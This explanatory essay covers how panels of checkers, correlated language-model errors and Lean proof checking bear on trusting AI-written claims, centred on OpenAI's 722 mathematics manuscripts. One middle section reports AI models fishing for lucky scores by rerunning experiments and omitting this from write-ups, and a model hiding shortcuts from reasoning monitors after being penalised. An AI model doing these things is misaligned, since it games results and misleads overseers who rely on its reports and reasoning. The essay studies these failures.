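Every checker is consistent, but the panel accepts each step and rejects the claim that both are right. This is called the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 for courts with several judges, and Poisson seems to have noticed something similar in 1837, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. A group can even reject a conclusion unanimously while a majority accepts every step towards it. In an example from List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should buy it only if the danger is serious, the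 device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so every point wins a majority, but all three workers oppose the purchase.

The dilemma resembles the preface paradox, with the share of votes in place of probability. List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority can't remove it. Consider any method that turns the checkers' judgements into a verdict on two steps, on their conjunction and on the denial of that conjunction. It can't meet all of these conditions:

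- It works for every combination of votes, provided each checker's own judgements are complete, consistent and closed under deduction.
- It treats all checkers alike.
- It treats all claims alike, so the verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, by the same rule for every claim.
- Its verdicts are also complete, consistent and closed under deduction.

The table proves this for three checkers. "Step 1 is right", "step 2 is right" and "at least one step is wrong" each have exactly two supporters, so the method has to accept all three or none. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that step 1 is wrong, that step 2 is wrong and that both are right, which can't all be true either. Similar splits exist for larger panels. With an even number of checkers, an even split over a single step is enough.

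A panel can avoid inconsistent verdicts by giving up one of the conditions, for example by letting a chairperson settle clashes or by requiring more than a bare majority. List and Pettit report that with k claims to vote on, the verdicts are always consistent if accepting a claim takes more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For two steps and their conjunction, that is more than two-thirds, so all three checkers have to agree. For 200 claims and the claim that all of them are true, it is more than 200/201, which requires unanimity on any panel of 201 people or fewer and would leave a great many claims undecided.

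The clash also disappears if the checkers can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the checker in the middle. This is possible if the checkers differ only in how strict they are. But such checkers find the same steps suspicious, so they may have much the same blind spots.

### Voting on steps or on the conclusion

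The most practical way to avoid this problem is to vote on some claims and deduce the rest. The panel in the table could vote on the steps and conclude that the argument is sound, or vote only on the conclusion and reject it. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, ask which procedure is more likely to give the right answer. They build on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows.

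Suppose each of three checkers judges each step correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority is then right about a given step 89.6% of the time. Applying Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas to this panel gives these chances of a correct verdict on the whole argument:

| The two steps | Voting on the steps | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80% | 70% |
| One right, one wrong | 91% | 93% |
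| Both wrong | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the steps is better at approving sound arguments. Voting on the conclusion is slightly better at stopping unsound ones, partly because of lucky mistakes. A checker who wrongly rejects step 1 and wrongly accepts step 2 still rejects the argument, which is the right verdict because step 2 is false. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that voting on the steps always does better if the panel has to be right for the right reasons. If any correct verdict counts, voting on the conclusion can do better when the panel is small, its members are weak and most of the arguments it sees are unsound.

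An overseer also has to consider how much harm each mistake would do. If each step is 99% likely to be right, voting on the conclusion becomes the better choice only when the harm from approving an unsound argument reaches about 198 times the benefit of approving a sound one.

The difference is much larger for long arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all correct, and each of three checkers judges each step correctly 99% of the time. Each checker has a 63% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one step. If they vote on the conclusion, they approve the argument only 30% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. If they vote on each step, they approve it 97% of the time, because two checkers rarely misjudge the same step.

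Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) extended the model and found that, under reasonable constraints, voting on the reasons tracks the truth better than any other procedure. It isn't always easy to carry out, because the panel has to agree on what the steps are, and an AI system may not have stated them all. People can also reason backwards from the conclusion to the steps. An analyst who is sure that the company is close to bankruptcy may take that as evidence against the cash figure in step 2. Even so, votes on the steps leave a record of why the panel approved an argument, so the overseer knows which approvals to reopen if a step later turns out to be wrong.

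### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The 97% depends on the three checkers making independent mistakes. A few shared mistakes lower it a lot, as with two routes to one lemma. If a tenth of each checker's mistakes are shared by all three, the figure falls to 88%. This matters because the cheapest way to form a panel is to ask several language models, which may make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance, since each question had three wrong options. On the larger one,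 where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues report that a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which used a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the trend has continued, an overseer who replaces three old models with three new ones gets better checkers that may be less independent.

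Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the official answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the leaderboard will count two models that both give the right answer as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most. It probably can't explain the whole pattern, because Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They compared these ratings with their own and again found that the models' errors were correlated.

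Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and pick the same wrong option on a third of those. An answer they agree on is then 98% likely to be right. If they are instead both wrong on 12% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 60% of those, the likelihood falls to 91%.

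Similarly, a model that grades other models marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't credit right answers to questions it had got wrong. Measured error rates may therefore be too low when a developer grades with its own model, as OpenAI does in its factuality tests, although a grader that can search the web should share fewer errors with the model it grades.

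They recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers. An overseer can do the same for a panel by counting how often the second checker catches an error that the first missed. If each catches 80% of all errors but the second catches only 30% of those the first missed, together they catch 86%, whereas independent checkers would catch 96%. A program that compares figures with the filing, or a person who phones the court, may add more than another model would, even if it catches fewer errors on its own.

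### Claims shaped by the wish to have them accepted

Unlike the accidental errors discussed so far in this section, some false claims reach the overseer because they are likely to be accepted. This happens because developers train AI systems on grades and sellers want their reports to pass inspection. Even a good check can fail against repeated attempts. If a system may submit ten versions of a false claim, and each independently has a 20% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is 89%.

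Something similar happened in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train language models. The target was the gain human researchers had achieved with a recent method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

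Both models reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in any one run, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. The models' working notes show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention them.

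Although the new techniques did little, the write-ups also described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". An overseer checking them sentence by sentence might have found a low error rate and still concluded that the models had succeeded. The researchers found the problem because they could compare the write-ups with the models' notes, and they had to check every result.

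Those notes are useful only as long as the system has no incentive to disguise them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model when its written reasoning showed signs of shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high grade without doing the task properly. Over the run, the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

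Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run it describes was small and played no part in any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

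Penalties can achieve less in training a model than with a human supplier. Suppose a supplier gains 10 whenever a padded claim gets through and pays 500 whenever someone catches one. Padding stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10/(10 + 500), or about 2%, so a modest number of random checks should deter it. A penalty in training, however, discourages only what the grader notices. It can teach a model to stop taking shortcuts or to take ones the grader misses, and the grader's figures look the same in both cases. The overseer therefore needs some checks whose results never go back into training.

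With such checks, the threshold rule still works, but the probabilities may be much lower than the write-ups suggest. An overseer could give a system some tasks where the method is known to be useless and count how often it reports success. Suppose it reports success on 30% of those tasks and on 90% of tasks where the method works. If only 10% of the methods it tries in real research are effective, only 25% of its reported successes are genuine. The overseer could not learn this from a track record that predates the system learning to please its grader.

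Normic support is harder to apply. If training rewarded write-ups that win approval, an inflated write-up is as ordinary an output as a confident guess. If the reruns counted as an explanation for each inflated result, these claims would pass the normic test however often they were false, like the figures from smudged scans. A log kept by separate software has better normic support, unless somebody has tampered with it.

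The knowledge rule gives the clearest answer. If the system would have written "the method improves the score" whether or not the method did so, nobody can come to know this by taking the system's word for it, even when it is true. An overseer following the rule would therefore refuse the claim before anyone had measured how often such claims are false. The overseer would also refuse many true claims, each of which would then need a check.

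In all three accounts, claims are judged one at a time, so a write-up can still mislead by what it leaves out. The overseer can address this by specifying in advance certain claims that the write-up must include, such as how many training runs the system made, which of them it reported and what earlier method it started from. Anyone can then see whether any are missing, and a false number of runs is an ordinary error that checking the log can catch.

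## A test case: 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by a model it had not released. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

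*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. When it was written, four days after the release, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. In November, *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project) put the share of papers with such code at about 45%. For the rest, readers have only the written argument. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI cautioned that some results without a formal version may contain errors.

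### How many of the manuscripts are wrong

Suppose each manuscript is 99% likely to contain a sound proof. On average, about seven of the 722 would then be unsound. If errors were independent, the chance that none is unsound would be

0.99⁷²² ≈ 0.0007

This is less than 0.1%. But the 99% is only an assumption, and the withdrawals neither confirm nor refute it. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, below the assumed 1%, but this counts only the errors that somebody found and OpenAI acknowledged within a day, when hardly anyone can have read more than a few manuscripts closely. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up. A withdrawal also shows only that a proof failed, so the theorem may still be true.

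The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, so the manuscripts aren't independent. If every mistake made three manuscripts unsound, an average of seven unsound ones would come from only about 2.4 mistakes, and the chance of all 722 being sound would rise from 0.07% to about 9%.

Other manuscripts in the set rely on one another too. One addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem with a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new manuscripts, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three arguments is independently 99% likely to be sound, there is a 97% chance that all three are. Manuscripts that don't cite each other may also share errors, because the same model wrote them all. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major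 math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that nobody outside the company knew the failure rate, but part of it is public. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 3,600 produced nothing that OpenAI chose to publish. The reliability of the release depends on how often OpenAI published a wrong solution to a problem the model couldn't solve. If that happened for just 1% of the unsolved problems, about 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or nearly a tenth. For 99% of the results to be right, OpenAI can have published wrong solutions to only about one in a thousand unsolved problems. That standard is realistic if the proofs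 were checked in Lean, but demanding otherwise.

To measure the error rate, an overseer would have to pick manuscripts at random and have specialists check them. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are unsound would take about 300 manuscripts without an error, and one manuscript in the set is 199 pages long. Formal proofs offer a less laborious way. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to add more of them as it obtains them. Choosing the next hundred manuscripts at random, trying to formalize them all in Lean, and counting those that broke down beyond repair would give good evidence about the others. The formal proofs will reveal little about the remaining manuscripts if OpenAI adds only the ones that go smoothly.

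### What a proof checker settles

To check a theorem in Lean, somebody first has to write the definitions, statement and proof in Lean's language. The software fills in routine details and passes the complete proof to a small program called the kernel, which tests every inference against fixed rules. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes the kernel as the part that people have to trust. The AI system that wrote the proof need not be reliable, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains a bad inference.

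This removes the doubt that grows with the length of an argument. Once the kernel has accepted a proof of 1,000 steps, that proof is hardly more doubtful than one of ten steps, because the kernel would have rejected a sign error in the middle. Mathematicians have other ways to make written proofs robust, but they need readers with time and expertise. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

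Three doubts remain, and the largest by far is whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, Lean will accept any theorem about all whole numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are no such numbers and so any claim about all of them is true. Real mismatches are harder to see. They may come from an assumption that is slightly too strong or a definition that leaves out an awkward case.

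*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives an idea of how common such mismatches are. People wrote Lean versions of 50 theorem statements from the Annals, one of the leading mathematics journals, and reviewed them by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked for discrepancies and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. After the team fixed all of these, nobody reported another mismatch. In FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, contributors had made 511 such fixes by October 2026.

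The same thing happens with software. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a proof about a garbage collector, the part of a program that frees memory no longer in use. Rocq, another proof checker, accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later an audit found that the specification for the program itself still relied on a condition that had stopped being true once programs could change data they had already stored. Every inference was correct, but part of the guarantee applied to a situation that no longer occurred.

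By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the original problems. Some of them would be quick to check. One manuscript proves that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard mathematical library, so a number theorist can compare it with the intended theorem in minutes. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the Lean check. Comparing a formal statement with the intended theorem is harder when the statement needs hundreds of lines of new definitions.

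Added axioms are easier to rule out. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so anyone could "prove" a hard theorem by adding it, or something equally strong, as an axiom. A placeholder called "sorry" also lets an author skip part of a proof. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. An AI system could also change the statement to an easier one and prove that instead. In *Updates*, a developer who writes as gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers not to trust an AI's proof merely because Lean has compiled it. The developer keeps the statements in a separate folder and uses two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check whether the finished proof matches them.

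The kernel could have a bug, but other people can export a proof and run it through a separately written checker. Lean's news page reports the launch of a public benchmark for such checkers. Because all the proofs rely on the same kernel, the doubt about it is almost the same for 300 proofs as for one, whereas doubts about separate statements add up.

### A mistaken report of a mistake

Readers who look for errors in AI-written proofs also make errors. In August 2026 Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki examined a chapter of an earlier collection, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The chapter proves that when two players who share entangled quantum particles play many rounds of a game at once, their chance of winning every round falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

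One lemma in the proof selects a few rounds such that, given that the players win those, their average chance of winning each of the others is at least 1 − δ. While the average chance of losing the remaining rounds is greater than δ, the procedure adds a round whose chance of losing is greater than δ. The Sienickis reported that OpenAI had printed the condition for adding a round with the chance of winning in place of the chance of losing. Their counterexample has δ = 0.1 and two rounds, which the players either win together, with a probability of 95%, or lose together. The average chance of winning is above 0.1, so the printed condition requires another round to be added, but neither round has a chance of losing above 0.1.

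On 25 August, Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the finding. They explain in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (2026) that OpenAI had written the chance of losing as the symbol for winning with a bar over it, and that the program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. Their counterexample was valid, but it refuted a line that isn't in OpenAI's proof, so the lemma needed no repair.

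They kept the rest of their audit, which found no confirmed error in the parts of the chapter they examined. The formal version had no "sorry" placeholders and used only the standard axioms, and they saw no obvious way its main theorem was weaker than the printed one. Sienicki and Sienicki later reviewed assessments of all ten chapters and found no surviving confirmed error of substance in any main result. They stress that this doesn't mean people have independently reconstructed all ten proofs, and they had also taken part in the assessments they were reviewing. Other researchers have reused the method of one chapter and proved a stronger version of another's theorem, which adds some support.

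When sound manuscripts greatly outnumber unsound ones, false alarms can outnumber correct objections. Suppose specialists read all 722, catch 80% of the unsound ones and wrongly object to 5% of the sound ones. If 1% are unsound, they will raise about six justified objections and 36 mistaken ones. A reader who hears of a reported error in a manuscript should stop relying on it until somebody has checked the typeset page, but shouldn't conclude yet that the proof is wrong. OpenAI's withdrawals are much stronger evidence of error, because the company had a strong incentive to defend its proofs if it could.

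### Accepting one manuscript

Under the threshold rule, the probability needed to accept a manuscript depends on how the reader will use it. Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results, so for now a wrong one mostly wastes mathematicians' time. A graduate student choosing what to read next can accept a manuscript that is 80% likely to be sound, but someone about to spend three years extending it may want 99% or more. Both need a probability for that particular manuscript, and one figure for all 722 is a poor substitute. At the least, manuscripts with a Lean proof should be in a separate reference class from those without.

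A Lean proof helps less when nobody has audited whether the formal statement matches the theorem. Suppose a written proof has a 1% chance of being unsound, and 22% of formal statements don't match the theorem, as in the *Annals* set before its audit. When the statement matches, the Lean proof settles the question. When it doesn't, the reader has only the written proof to rely on. The remaining doubt is therefore 22% of 1%, or 0.22%. An audit that brought mismatches down to 1% would reduce it to 0.01%. These figures assume that a mismatch is no more likely when the written proof is unsound. That is probably too generous, since a system that can't prove a theorem may formalise an easier one instead.

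Evidence gives a claim normic support only if an error would need explaining. Knowing only that this model's proofs are usually right doesn't provide that support, because a slip somewhere in those 199 pages wouldn't need a special explanation. A specialist who has followed the whole argument has better support, and so does anyone who has a Lean proof with a short, familiar statement. That theorem could be unproved only if a standard definition were faulty or the kernel had accepted a bad inference, and either would be astonishing. But when an AI system has written pages of new definitions, a mismatch between them and the intended concepts would be unsurprising, and the theorem has no more normic support than the assumption that they match.

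The knowledge account gives similar advice for somewhat different reasons. Even a careful reader could not have known the results of the three withdrawn manuscripts by reading them on 6 October. The two that depended on the faulty construction may contain no other mistake, in which case a reader could have known only that their theorems hold if the construction works. An unchecked manuscript from a source that makes sign errors could easily be wrong, so taking the model's word for it doesn't give knowledge even when the proof is sound. When a result has a Lean proof and somebody competent has read the statement, the reader would not have received the proof if it had been faulty. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so for most of the others outsiders have to judge safety by the checks the proof has since passed rather than by how the model worked.

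### Accepting the whole set

Three of the 722 proofs were unsound, so nobody should accept that all of them were sound. If each of the other 719 is 99% likely to be sound, the probability that at least one is unsound is 99.9%. An overseer with a threshold of 0.99 or a little below would then accept each proof and also accept that at least one of them is unsound. The 200-claim report was too short to produce this contradiction.

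Lean proofs for 45% of the original set barely change this. Even if those 325 were certainly correct, the other 397 would contain about four unsound proofs on average, with only a 2% chance of containing none. The formalised part alone is much more likely to be free of errors. The table uses the estimates above and assumes errors are independent.

| Evidence for 325 manuscripts | Chance that a given one is unsound | Chance that all 325 are sound |
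|---|---|---|
| Written proof only | 1% | 4% |
| Lean proof, 22% of statements wrong | 0.22% | 49% |
| Lean proof, 1% of statements wrong | 0.01% | 97% |

After a good audit of the statements, the threshold rule would therefore allow an overseer to accept all 325 together for many purposes. Normic support would too, because it passes from separate claims to their conjunction. The two accounts still disagree about the unformalised manuscripts. If specialists had followed each of those proofs and found it convincing, Smith's account would support the claim that all 397 are sound, despite the 2%.

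The withdrawals don't change that verdict, because OpenAI named the three manuscripts. If it had announced only that one manuscript in the set was unsound, then on Smith's view readers should give up the weakest, presumably starting with those that have no Lean proof. On the knowledge account, a reader might know that each of the 325 theorems is true, and could then know that all of them are. For the 397, the chance of being in a position to know that they are all sound is at most 2%, so under Dutant and Littlejohn's rule the reader shouldn't believe that they are.

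### Building on ten of them

Suppose a mathematician writes a paper whose proof needs ten of the unformalised results. If each of their proofs has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is at least 90%, however the errors are correlated, and 90.4% if they are independent. If the paper's own argument is also 99% reliable, and its errors are independent of the others, the chance that the whole proof is sound falls to 89.5%. The new result would therefore fail a 90% threshold that each of the ten would easily have passed.

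The true figure may be lower still, because the ten manuscripts have premises of their own. If each of the ten depends on two others, as the paper on Hilbert's problem does, the new paper rests on as many as 30 manuscripts. If the 99% covers only a manuscript's own reasoning, the chance that all 30 are sound is about 74%. Anyone who builds on the set should therefore trace the dependencies first. They may also find that all ten rely on the same lemma, which they should then check first.

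Mathematicians already have a good way to handle this, having for decades published theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The mathematician could likewise prove that the new result holds if the ten earlier ones do. That conditional claim is 99% likely to be right, and a reader can know it without knowing whether the ten are true. It also has normic support if readers have followed the new argument. The mathematician shouldn't drop the condition just because each of the ten seemed acceptable by itself. A rule based on normic support would allow dropping it if all ten had that support, but the threshold rule would require much better proofs of all ten.

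Lean offers a way to get them. If all ten results have formal proofs, the mathematician can write the new argument in Lean too and have it use the formal statements directly. If one of those statements is weaker than its author intended, Lean will accept the new proof only if the weaker version is enough. To trust the conclusion, a reader needs to check the last theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but doesn't need to compare the ten intermediate statements with the printed ones, so doubts about them no longer accumulate.

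This is becoming practical even for work that people wrote without Lean in mind. By 2 October 2026, a system from the company Axiom Math had produced accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. If no system could yet formalise two of a mathematician's ten results, the mathematician would still have to write "if these two hold" at the start of the paper, but a careful reader would have two proofs to study instead of ten.
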